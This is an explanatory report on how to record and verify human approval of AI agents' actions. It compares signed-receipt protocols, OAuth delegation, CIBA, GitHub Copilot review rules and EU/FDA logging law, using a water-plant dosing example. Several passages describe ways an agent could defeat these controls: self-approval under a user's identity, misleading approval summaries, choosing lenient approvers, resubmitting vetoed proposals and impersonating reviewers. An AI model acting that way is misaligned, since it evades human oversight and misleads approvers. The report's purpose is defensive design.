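Moving the key to Ruth's phone achieves little if the service also controls the directory. The service couldn't forge Ruth's signature, but it could enrol its own key under her name and sign with that. Schrock therefore requires the plant to sign the directory with a key the plant controls. If the plant delegates signing to the service, a plant administrator or a group of existing approvers must also sign every new entry. When only the service has signed the directory, anyone checking an approval must treat that approval as class C, even if it came from a phone.

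The draft now claims less than it did. In July, Schrock described the receipt as binding "a named, accountable human approver" to an action. By mid-August the wording was "an enrolled approver key", which is the most a signature can establish.

The draft's rule against self-approval is that the "initiator of an action MUST NOT be an approver of that action". Its effect depends on who counts as the initiator, which in the draft's examples is an AI agent. If an operator directed that agent and then approved the action, comparing the initiator field with her name would not reveal the self-approval. To prevent this, the plant has to leave her off the list of eligible approvers for that change. Schrock's checking procedure supports such an exclusion, because it rejects any set of approvers that doesn't match the plant's list, even if the signatures are valid.

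When a change needs two approvals, an attacker might combine Ruth's approval from one attempt with a colleague's from another. To prevent this, Schrock has both people sign the same random identifier for the attempt. The controller, or another component it trusts, must issue the identifier so that whoever presents the approvals can't choose it.

Approvers also sign refusals, so an investigator can establish which enrolled approver rejected a dose change. The protocol doesn't allow a refused request to be approved later.

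Before the dose changes, the check returns one of three results: satisfied, refuse or indeterminate. "Indeterminate" covers cases such as an unreachable list of revoked keys, and the controller must not treat it as a pass. In the strongest kind of deployment, the dosing controller runs the check itself, so bypassing the check requires control of the controller. A weaker kind puts the check in separate software between the agent and the controller, so anyone who can change that software can bypass the check. In the weakest kind, the action goes ahead regardless and the receipts are used only for audit.

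Schrock has published formal models showing that, under their assumptions, the protocol prevents reuse and self-approval. The models don't yet cover the approver directory or the log's signed roots. The reference implementation also lacks the rule that downgrades a directory signed only by the service, although the argument against trusting such a directory is central to the design. In outside testing in July 2026, a separately written verifier passed 164 test cases, but more cases have been added since.

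### Kumaresan's counter-sign

In counter-sign, the agent signs an *Intent*, a request that contains the proposed action, the permitted approvers and their keys, the number of approvals required, a deadline and a default outcome. Each approver answers with a signed *Countersignature*. As in Schrock's design, the company coordinating the approvals can't decide alone whose keys count. The organisation uses a separate key to attest each entry in an enrolment registry, and the person enrolling has to prove that they control the key being enrolled.

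When an Intent needs a quorum, meaning more than one approval, each approval must come from a different enrolled person using their own key. A single rejection ends the request at once, no matter how many others have approved. This is a sensible default for a chlorine cut, because the worst result of a mistaken veto is usually that the dose stays the same. It would be a poor rule for an urgent correction to a dangerous dose, because one confused approver could block it.

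The veto is final only for that Intent. An agent could submit the same dose again under a new identifier, perhaps to other approvers, so the plant would need to watch for repeated proposals.

Kumaresan's treatment of timeouts addresses the ambiguity in "approved: control-room-2". If nobody answers in time, the default outcome applies and the coordinating service signs a receipt for it, which lists the actor as "default:timeout" in the draft's example. If the service was honest, an investigator could then tell an expired timer from a supervisor's approval.

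The protections are weaker when an action needs only one approval. Kumaresan then allows the service to vouch for the approver without a signature from the person's own key, which resembles Schrock's class C. The draft also forbids "approve" as the default for quorums, but not for single approvals. A plant that relies on one night supervisor would itself have to require that signature and forbid "approve" as the default.

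Another problem is that the agent sets the terms of its own approval, because the Intent it signs contains the list of approvers, the quorum and the default. A compromised agent could ask for one lenient approver instead of two strict ones. Kumaresan's draft leaves policy decisions out of scope, and its procedure for resolving an Intent has no step that compares these terms with rules from elsewhere. The plant would have to make that comparison before acting.

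The Intent also contains a summary for the human reader. In the draft's example request to pay a vendor, the summary omits the vendor's name and the amount. An approver who saw only the summary would not know what she was authorising, but her signature would still verify.

### The formal proofs and their assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues deal with the display more thoroughly. Their design, Agent Step-Up, puts a gateway on a separate machine that the agent can't control. The agent sends the gateway a proposed action, and the gateway's policy determines whether the action is allowed, denied or sent to the user for a decision. If the user has to decide, the gateway stores the action, builds an approval card from the stored version and sends it to the user's phone. After the phone signs, the gateway executes the stored action. If the agent has meanwhile submitted different details, the gateway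 refuses to run anything.

The card lists every recipient or other target, makes invisible characters visible, and keeps the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Checking a passkey signature took a median of 3.4 milliseconds, excluding network delay and the person's reading time, so the check itself adds little delay.

The design aims for seven properties.

| Property | What it would mean at the water plant |
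|---|---|
| P1. Agent independence | The AI system can't read, forge, answer, overlay or replay an approval |
| P2. Effect binding | The controller applies exactly the dose that the phone signed |
| P3. Freshness and single use | An approval expires and works once |
| P4. Trusted rendering | Trusted software builds the card from the action, and different actions produce different cards |
| P5. Non-repudiation | An outsider with the public key can verify that the phone signed this approval |
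| P6. Scope integrity | Permission for "similar" changes covers only the limits the approver signed |
| P7. Flood resistance | The AI system can't obtain approval by sending request after request |

The paper's attacks on existing products, and its audit of ten agent runtimes, found that many approval steps lack several of these properties.

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. They modelled the agent as an attacker who chooses every proposed action and can send any message to the gateway, but can't break the cryptography. Tamarin's analysis covers an unlimited number of sessions, which ordinary testing can't do.

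They gave Tamarin 53 *lemmas*, precise statements to prove or refute, and all 53 came out as expected. The design has fewer than 53 proven security properties, though, because some lemmas describe weaker designs, or the same design with an assumption removed, and for many of those they expected Tamarin to find an attack. Others confirm that approvals can succeed, since a system that never executes anything would trivially satisfy most safety rules.

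The main results rest on three assumptions:

- H1: the person decides from the trusted part of the card, and not from the agent's explanation.
- H2: only the holder of the device can enrol a user's first key.
- H3: the page that asks the phone for a signature shows the same action that the phone is signing.

| Result | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| Each approval causes at most one execution | None |
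| If an action executes, the user's device signed that action | H2 |
| If an action executes, the user approved that action | H1, H2 and H3 |

The second and third results are very different. When Kodathala and colleagues removed H1, Tamarin found a case in which the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice". The user believes the description and approves. When they removed H3, the page could show one action and have the phone sign another. In both cases, they could still prove that the device had signed the action that ran. An investigator could therefore hold a valid signature from Ruth's phone for a dose that she did not mean to approve.

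The assumptions correspond to three things that no signature proves. H2 concerns whose key it is. A signature shows that the key enrolled under Ruth's identifier signed the dose change, but the only evidence that the key is hers is the directory entry. A careful identity check makes that entry more believable, but an auditor still can't confirm it by calculation.

The honesty of the screen, H3, is a problem because the part of the phone that signs a WebAuthn challenge doesn't display it, so Ruth has to trust the page. Schrock considers this the most serious risk in the receipt protocol. For high-value actions, the draft requires the important values to appear on a second display that the approval service doesn't control. At the plant, this could be the dosing controller's panel. An optional check in Schrock's protocol can show that trusted software prepared the right text, but not that the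 text reached the screen.

H1 depends on the approver. Someone who didn't read the card, or who read "0.8 mg/L" without realising that it is too low for the night's conditions, would produce the same signature as someone who had checked it properly. Kodathala and colleagues tested simulated people and AI models as approvers, so their paper offers no evidence on how often human approvers read what they sign. Schrock recommends that organisations measure this by recording how quickly people sign and how often they refuse, and by running agreed drills in which the screen doesn't match the action.

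In Agent Step-Up, the person who gives the agent its task also approves its actions. The design separates the approver from the agent, but it doesn't provide a second human, and a plant that wanted one would have to add Schrock's or Kumaresan's quorum rules. In the paper's trials, there was no measurable difference between using the phone and using a trusted card on the agent's own machine, but none of those trials compromised that machine's display. If an attacker takes over the machine, a card on its screen offers little protection, and a click on it leaves no signature for an outsider to check.

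### Payments and medical records

Payment law required something like action binding well before AI agents needed it. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European technical standards from 2018 require the authentication code for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, a rule called *dynamic linking*. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. A thief who intercepts the code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €4,000 somewhere else.

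Two fields are enough to describe a simple payment, but many actions by AI agents have more details that matter. If a dosing approval covered only the pump and the dose, an agent approved to dose at 0.8 mg/L for an hour could continue for a week. The newer designs therefore hash the whole action. If the bank can compute the payment code itself, the code can't prove to outsiders that the customer approved the payment. Because the payer normally approves her own payment, dynamic linking also doesn't address how to keep the approver separate from the proposer.

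Unlike payment codes, medical standards have a place for the approver's name. DICOM, the standard format for medical images and their accompanying reports, gives each structured report a flag showing whether someone has verified it. If the flag is set to "verified", the report must include the verifier's name and organisation, with the date and time of verification. A separate field identifies the author, which may be a device. If an AI system drafts a report and a radiologist checks it, the report can therefore name the system as author and the radiologist as verifier.

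FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records between computer systems, has similar fields. Software can use its Provenance record type to list everyone involved in producing a result and give each a function, such as author or verifier, but hospitals don't have to use it for every result. A diagnostic report can have the status "final", which means an authorised person has verified it, even if the optional field for the clinician who interpreted the result is empty.

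The water plant could easily copy these fields, and its log would then show a name, a function and a time instead of "control-room-2". Software would still fill in the name, usually from whichever account was open. Both medical standards allow digital signatures, but a report can name its verifier without one. If someone leaves a screen unlocked, the wrong name can therefore end up in a report, just as it can in a control-room log.

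## Delegation: telling a person's act from an agent's

An AI agent that works under Ruth Adler's login can act in her name all night, far longer than the few minutes a colleague might have at her unlocked screen. If the agent uses her account to read the probes, draft a dose change, submit it and even approve it, the water plant's log records every step as Ruth's. An investigator would find an individual account, a valid sign-in and the right role, but still wouldn't know whether any person had made the decision.

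Signed approvals help show that Ruth herself consented, because the agent can't use the key on her phone. They don't show who drafted the proposal or who took the other actions logged under her name.

### Impersonation and delegation

Much of the software that acts for people online does so through OAuth, a family of standards in which an *authorisation server* gives a program a *token*. The token is a short statement of whom the program may act for and what it may do. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can exchange one token for another, and how the new token can express either impersonation or delegation.

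Under impersonation, the dosing controller can't distinguish the agent from Ruth. Another part of the login system may be able to, but the standard doesn't require it. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity alongside hers.

A program asking for a token must send a *subject token*, which represents the person it will act for. It may also send an *actor token*, which represents the program itself. Without the actor token, delegation is impossible and the program can only impersonate the person. Even when the program sends both, the authorisation server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. A plant that wants delegation therefore has to check that its agents send actor tokens and that its server issues tokens naming both parties.

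A delegation token for the dosing agent might contain these fields, among others:

```
{"iss": "https://login.plant.example",
 "aud": "https://dosing.plant.example",
 "scope": "propose_dose",
 "sub": "ruth.adler",
 "act": {"sub": "dosing-agent-2"}}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the system that should accept it. The subject, `sub`, is Ruth, and the actor, `act`, is the agent. Without the last line, this would be an impersonation token and would identify only Ruth to the controller.

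The `act` field lets the controller refuse any approval that arrives with an agent as its actor. Under impersonation there is no such field to check, so the controller can't apply this rule. Delegation alone doesn't prevent self-approval. If the plant gave the agent a token whose scope included approving doses, and the controller didn't have this rule, the agent could approve its own proposal, but the log would show that it had.

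The token also shows only that the authorisation server let the agent act for Ruth, not that she approved this dose or knew about it. A token that lasts an hour could cover dozens of proposals. The `act` field also does not indicate whether the actor is a person or a program. In one of the standard's examples, the actor is "admin@example.com", which looks like a human administrator. The plant would need a register of agents, or a strict naming rule, to be sure that "dosing-agent-2" is software.

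### Chains of agents

Suppose Ruth gives a job to a planning agent, which passes part of it to the dosing agent. The token can record this by putting one actor inside another:

```
{"sub": "ruth.adler",
 "act": {"sub": "dosing-agent-2",
         "act": {"sub": "planning-agent-1"}}}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the current request, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. An investigator can trace the path from Ruth to the planning agent to the dosing agent, which partly closes the attribution gap left when agents hand tasks to each other.

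The controller can make less use of this history. Jones and colleagues require whoever receives the token to base access decisions only on its top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the plant had barred the planning agent from anything to do with disinfectant, a controller that followed the standard would have to ignore the nested entry and judge the request by Ruth and the dosing agent. A check that needs the history, such as whether an approving agent contributed to the proposal, has to use a separate record of who proposed what.

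A chain of delegation can be hard to stop, because each exchange is a one-time event that does not tightly link the new token to the old one. If Ruth cancels the token she gave the planning agent, the token the dosing agent obtained with it may keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the token in one of the standard's examples lasts a minute.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to fill these gaps, but none is a finished standard. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegation across different types of token, or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, address the lack of common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain of actors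 in token exchange. They define six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain a recipient sees. A company may not want a supplier to learn the names of all its internal agents, but the supplier's investigator can't trace the agents whose names are hidden. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposed a broader approach, giving the agent its own identity token and a delegation token that links the agent to the user's identity and limits what it may do. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, recommended in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents stop impersonating users and act under explicit delegation instead. NIST's 2026 concept paper is at an earlier stage and doesn't prescribe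 a method.

### A working system that links agents to users

PegasusAI Studio uses a simpler method. It is a website where scientists use AI agents to write and run *workflows*, long chains of computing jobs, on shared clusters. According to Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) in *Pegasus AI Studio*, a scientist signs in with her institutional account. The system then starts a private environment for her and creates a new credential in her name for the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. Everything in that environment, including the agents, runs with her identity and credential.

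No agent has a service account, a shared login, or any privilege that its user lacks. Every job can therefore be traced to one person, which isn't possible with the water plant's "control-room-2". But this arrangement also fits the RFC's definition of impersonation, although the paper doesn't use that term. In the scheduler and the audit trail, a job submitted by an agent looks the same as one submitted by its user.

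By default, Studio's agents may edit files in the user's project without asking, but they need the user's approval before submitting any workflow or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where an edit could change the agent's own permission settings. A submission should therefore follow a human decision, but the user's name on the job doesn't prove that it did. The same name would appear on a job sent in "autopilot" mode, which lets the agent act without confirmation. The developers have not yet enabled this mode for any type of action. Detailed traces of the agents' commands could help distinguish approved jobs from autopilot ones, but Studio keeps them only for users who opt in.

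The evidence that actions stay attributable comes mainly from one case, a reconstruction of the Event Horizon Telescope's black-hole images. Two runs failed because some required software packages were missing. With the user's approval, an agent rebuilt the packages and resubmitted the workflow, and all 55 jobs then succeeded under the user's identity. Thareja and colleagues chose their own cases, and Studio's users so far have mostly been its developers and their collaborators. The case shows that the work stayed linked to the user after a repair, but it didn't test whether a misbehaving agent could bypass the approval step.

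This may be enough for a computing centre. Its staff need to know whose allocation to charge and whom to call when a job causes problems, and the user is responsible whether she or one of her agents acted. But an investigator at the water plant has to find out whether a person decided to cut the chlorine, and can't tell from an identity that Ruth shares with her agent.

### Asking the person somewhere else

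Studio's agents ask for consent inside the environment in which they run. CIBA, short for Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, is an OpenID standard that moves the question to another device. Its designers had situations such as a bank teller or a call centre in mind, where one party starts a request and the customer confirms it on her own phone. At the water plant it would work like this:

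1. The approval software sends the authorisation server a request that identifies Ruth, with a short message for her to read.
2. The server returns a reference number for the request and contacts Ruth's phone directly.
3. Ruth proves her identity on the phone and accepts or refuses.
4. The software either keeps asking the server for the result or waits for the server to send word. If Ruth has accepted, it receives a token.

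The agent never handles Ruth's PIN, and it can't press the button for her as it could in a shared browser session. Her answer travels from her phone to the server without passing through the agent. This separation depends on the second device, however. If Ruth answers through a web page on the computer that the agent operates, the two channels are not separate in practice.

CIBA by itself establishes that Ruth approved a request, but it is weaker evidence of what the request was. Its short message helps her match the prompt on her phone to the transaction in front of her, but doesn't fully describe the action. If the agent sends the request itself, it may also write that message, so the plant would still need action binding and a trusted display. The server returns a token, so an outsider has to trust that the server issued it only after Ruth agreed, much as with Schrock's class C approvals.

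The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group works on a common way for software to check whether a policy permits an action. It also has a draft Access Request and Approval Profile, dated July 2026.

### Is the requester an independent approver?

Suppose the record correctly shows that Ruth asked for a change, an agent drafted it, and Ruth approved it. Whether the approver was separate from the proposer depends on whether asking for the change makes Ruth a proposer.

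GitHub, where many programmers store and review code, has had to decide this for its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. When a developer gives the agent a task, it opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can examine before somebody merges it into the main code. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. But Copilot is the author of these, so without a further rule the developer who asked for the change could approve it alone.

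As of September 2026, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, the developer's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. An earlier version of the page stated more explicitly that this applies to whoever asked Copilot for the pull request, and that this person may still press "approve". During the 2025 preview, GitHub had blocked the requester from approving at all. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* still describes that block, and says its purpose is to ensure an independent review before the merge. The newer rule seems better for attribution, because the record can show that the requester looked at the change without treating her as a second party.

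The formal rule for separation of duties counts whoever directed an agent among the proposers. The strongest reason for the rule is to guard against dishonesty. Without it, a developer who wants to plant a flaw in the code could tell the agent what to write, then approve the agent's proposal under her own name without anyone else having a chance to object. The rule also helps with mistakes in the request. If Ruth misreads the flow rate and asks for 0.8 mg/L, the agent may carry out her request perfectly, and she won't find the mistake by checking the result against what she asked for.

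On the other hand, the requester didn't write the change, so she sees it with fresher eyes than an ordinary author would. She also knows best what she wanted. If the agent misunderstood her, a colleague who sees only the finished change may still find it reasonable.

Which of these matters more depends on whether errors start in the request or with the agent. Suppose the requester misses every error that was already in her request, but only 10% of those the agent introduced. Suppose also that a colleague, who knows less about the aim, misses 30% of each kind. If the two reviewers' misses are otherwise independent, the results are as follows.

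| Share of errors that began in the request | Requester alone misses | Colleague alone misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 30% | 6% |
| 22% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 55% | 30% | 17% |

With these invented figures, the requester is the better single reviewer as long as fewer than about 22% of errors begin in her request. Using both reviewers is better than using either alone in every row. GitHub's rule doesn't guarantee that both will review, because it requires only the colleague's approval. A requester who knows that her approval won't count might leave the review to her colleague, and in the top row the team would then miss 30% of errors instead of the 19% she would have missed alone.

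### Letting the author count

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, allows teams to choose a looser rule. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* is the guide to a public-beta product that checks GitHub pull requests against a team's policy file. The policy sets how many people, or "seats", a change needs, and the pull request's author can fill one of them. Similar-looking settings therefore have different effects:

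| Number required | People besides the requester, for a Copilot pull request on GitHub | People besides the author, under Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

The GitHub column is based on the assumption that only people give approvals. Anthropic warns that with one seat, nobody but the author has to look at a change, and that with no seats, a bot's pull request can merge without any person seeing it. Teams can also write a rule that requires approval from somebody other than an author.

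In a team that relies on agents, the "author" of a pull request may well be someone who told an agent what to write. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese trade publication's summary of a company post from October 2026. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, as long as failures don't increase. A classifier sorts changes by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval once they pass automated checks, medium-risk ones need one, and high-risk ones need two.

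The main argument for this is the volume of code changes. Changes to Anthropic's shared code rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, and the company considers it extremely difficult for people to review code line by line at that pace. Between June and September, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

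These are the company's own figures about a product it sells, and they are weak evidence that a second person is unnecessary. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) notes that the automated reviews were part of a broader process, and @IT lists staged releases and quick rollbacks among the other layers. A large increase in small, safe changes would also lower the share that needs reversing. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reversed changes would have risen by 20%. Reversals also count only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so a flaw that a dishonest author planted carefully might never appear in the figures.

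The looser rule makes most sense where a team can undo mistakes quickly. A wrong sentence in a help page takes minutes to fix, so the author's own check may be enough. At the water plant, someone other than the requester should still approve a large dose change.

### When the second party is also an agent

GitHub's rule excludes the requester, but the approver who replaces her may not be a person. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot code review give an approval that counts towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. It is unclear from the announcement about approvals whether Copilot may approve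 those as well. If it may, a repository that requires one approval could merge a change that one Copilot agent wrote and another approved. The requester, the only person involved, could not supply the required approval, and the Copilot reviewer might well miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the change.

GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced explicit fields that let other software identify Copilot's reviews and comments, so an auditor can separate them from people's. The fields cover only Copilot. Suppose Ana assigns a task to Copilot, and her colleague Ben has a different agent running under his login. If Ben's agent approves Copilot's pull request with his credentials, GitHub will record the approval as Ben's and count it, because Ben isn't the requester. The log will name Ana and Ben, though neither has read the change. A rule that the requester can't approve therefore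 works only if agents don't impersonate the people who can.

### Who counts as having asked

Both GitHub's rule and the formal one depend on who the requester is, and that isn't always clear. Help Net Security describes a case at Anthropic in which a product manager asked an agent whether anyone was already fixing a confusing help page. The agent opened a pull request with a correction, a documentation reviewer approved it, and it was merged that evening. The manager had prompted the change without quite asking for it. If she had approved it herself, it would be debatable whether she was approving her own proposal.

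Ruth starts the water plant's dosing agent at 22:00 with its usual settings, and at 03:12 it proposes a cut in the chlorine dose that she never mentioned. She could reasonably approve the proposal, because she has no particular stake in it and wouldn't be judging her own instruction. If she had told the agent at 03:00 to save chlorine, the proposal would be partly hers, and someone else should decide whether to approve it.

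A sensible test is whether the person's instructions shaped this particular action. The delegation token isn't enough to apply it, because `sub` is "ruth.adler" whether they did or not. A controller that barred the token's subject from approving would stop Ruth, the night supervisor, from approving anything her agent proposed, even on nights when she is the only qualified person on site. To apply the test, the plant has to keep Ruth's timestamped instructions to the agent alongside the proposal.

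## Laws, standards and courts: when a name must be recorded

Few laws would require the water plant to log Ruth Adler's name, and none discussed here would require it to keep her instructions alongside the agent's proposal. Laws that require naming the person behind a decision apply mainly to particular industries, and most predate AI agents.

The table compares the EU's AI Act with rules for two industries and with two security standards. The EU's algorithmic-trading rules cover firms whose software decides when to buy or sell. 21 CFR Part 11 is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rule on electronic records and signatures, and Annex 11 covers computer systems in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and others may adopt. IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for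 industrial control systems, which usually binds a plant only if a contract or regulator requires it.

| Text | Must the record identify a person? | Must the system authenticate them? | Must the approver be someone else? | How long must the record last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes, everyone who verifies a match | Not stated | Two people must verify, but one may be the operator | At least six months |
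| AI Act, other high-risk systems | No | Not stated | No | At least six months |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Yes, for software changes; a person or an algorithm for trading decisions | The firm must manage identities and access, but chooses how | For blocked orders, the risk function must also check | Five years for high-frequency orders |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, with the time and the meaning of the signature | Yes | Other FDA rules decide | As long as the signed record |
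| EU Annex 11 (2011) | Yes, anyone who enters, changes, confirms or deletes data | Yes, through access controls | A second person or validated software must check critical manual entries | Other manufacturing rules decide |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes | Yes | Only if the organisation selects that control | The organisation decides |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | Yes, but individually only from security level 2 | Yes | Only at security level 4 | No fixed period |

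### Two people for a face match

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets common rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, the duty to log the people who check a system's output applies to only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement.

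Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such a system to find banned fans, and the system matches a man at the gate to a photograph on the list. Under Article 14(5), staff may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12(3)(d) requires that the system be able to log who those people are. The logs must also cover the start and end of each use, the database searched and the input that produced the match.

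An investigator would therefore have the names, the image and the database. But the Act doesn't require a signature linking them, or specify how the system should establish who the two people are. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist interference by unauthorised third parties, but that requirement doesn't seem aimed at a colleague using an unlocked screen.

The Act also doesn't require both verifiers to be independent of whoever ran the search. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73*, a non-profit's copy of the Act's explanation of the rule, allows them to come from one or more organisations and to include the person operating the system. (Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties.) A guard who picks an image and starts the search can therefore be one of the two verifiers. The formal rule for separation of duties would count her as a proposer and require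 two other people, while the Act requires only one. This is like a code-review policy that requires two approvals and lets the author give one of them.

This still stops a lone dishonest guard. How well it catches honest mistakes depends on how "separately" is applied in practice, because the article doesn't forbid the second person from seeing the first person's answer. According to the recital, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic log entries for the separate checks could be enough. Two entries nine seconds apart might satisfy an auditor without showing that the second person looked at the photograph. Experiments on pairs of people comparing faces could measure how much a second check adds.

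EU or national law can waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that it is disproportionate there. A false match can have some of its worst consequences in those fields, such as an arrest. It is also unclear whether the log must then identify an officer who verifies a match alone. Article 12(3)(d) has no exception of its own, which suggests that it should. But the article refers to verification under Article 14(5), so an authority could argue that without the two-person rule the log need not identify anyone.

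Under Article 26(10), police who use such a system on recorded material in a targeted search for a suspect must also ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, to authorise the use beforehand or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts. A judge is much more independent than a guard's colleague, but approves the use of the system, not the resulting match.

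### Oversight without named entries

The naming duty applies to a narrow category of systems. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. The European Commission's examples of excluded uses include software that groups images from a crime scene, possibly including faces, without matching anyone against an external database.

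The water plant's dosing agent would probably be high-risk for a different reason. The Act's list includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water. Under the amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used solely for efficiency or convenience. An agent that can cut the disinfectant by a third seems to qualify as a safety component.

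The plant would then have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They would need to be able to override the agent and to stop it in a safe state. The system would also have to record events automatically, and the plant would have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. But the Act wouldn't require the plant to name anybody on an approval, so a compliant plant could have a log line reading "approved: control-room-2".

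The Act's general requirement of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose probably does not include a duty to record names, though a regulator might argue that it does. The requirement concerns how the system functions, and the naming duty appears only in the paragraph on remote biometric identification. That paragraph would be unlikely to add the duty if the general wording already covered it.

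As of October 2026, even the biometric duty doesn't yet apply, because the amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, including remote biometric identification and water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
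| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The amendments do not change Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, so the same people must appear in the logs, but from a later date. The recitals in the official text on EUR-Lex mention delays in preparing the technical standards that would help companies comply.

Most systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A private stadium could install face recognition in November 2027, leave the system's design unchanged and never be required to log its verifiers.

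### Trading rules: a person or an algorithm

Since January 2018, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* has required investment firms to record who approved changes to their software. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. For every material change, the firm must be able to determine when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

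An auditor could use these fields to check whether the maker and the approver were different people, but the article doesn't require them to be. A small firm could enter its chief programmer as both, unless another rule prohibited it.

Firms must also have a *kill functionality*, a way of immediately cancelling any or all of their unexecuted orders. ESMA, the EU's financial-markets regulator, expects a single decision to be enough to do this. This fits the argument that a dangerous system should be easy to stop. To cancel the right orders, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each one. The article on the kill functionality doesn't separately require a record of who used it.

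If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the firm's system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. Only one person is needed for the restart, so a firm that wants to require two must set that rule itself.

The strictest approval rule concerns orders that the firm's safety checks have blocked. Suppose an algorithm tries to place a €50 million order when the firm's limit is €10 million. If the firm still wants to send it, the exception must be temporary, limited to that trade and justified by exceptional circumstances. The risk-management function must verify the request, and a designated individual must authorise it.

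The regulation also requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control, so that nobody can hide unauthorised trading. The check on a blocked order should therefore come from someone with a different job and different incentives, which offers more protection than just requiring a second name. But the rule doesn't prohibit the trader from being the designated individual. A firm that let him authorise his own blocked orders would be relying on the risk function alone.

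Companion rules cover reports to regulators about completed trades. In the UK version, the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* describes a field for the person or algorithm that made the decision. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* describes a separate field for the person or algorithm that chose where or how to carry it out. The FCA's *Article 6 Designation to identify natural persons* (2017) identifies people by a country code followed by a national identifier, which distinguishes traders who share a name.

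If software made the decision, the firm reports the algorithm in this field rather than the trader who happened to be signed in, which reduces the risk of impersonation. But the field then doesn't identify a person, so an investigator has to find the responsible people through other records. When several people make a decision together, the firm reports only the one with primary responsibility, so the report can't show whether a second person reviewed the decision.

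Firms that use high-frequency trading must keep their order records for five years, while the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. If the water plant kept its logs for only six months, they might be gone before anyone connected an illness with a change in the chlorine dose.

### Medicines: what a signature means

Of the texts compared here, 21 CFR Part 11 comes closest to requiring the whole chain from act to person. It applies when companies keep or submit electronic records that FDA rules require. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. A similar entry at the water plant would show whether Ruth wrote a proposal or approved it, which a name and time alone would not.

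Under Part 11, the company must verify a person's identity before issuing an electronic signature and may never reassign that signature to anyone else. Unlike NIST's SP 800-63-4, Part 11 doesn't grade how thorough the identity check is. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password. The company must ensure that using somebody else's signature would take at least two people working together. It would fail this requirement if an IT administrator could reset Ruth's password and sign as her without help.

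Letting an agent work in a signed-in session exposes a weakness in the signature rule. During one continuous period of access, the first signature requires every component, but later ones require only one that the signer alone can use. If the agent can reach a saved password, the signer is no longer the only one who can use it. The company would have broken the rule by letting the agent use the signature, but the record would still show the employee's name.

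Other FDA rules already let a machine replace one of two people in some drug manufacturing tasks. One person normally adds an ingredient to a batch and another verifies it, but if automated equipment adds the ingredient, one person checking is enough.

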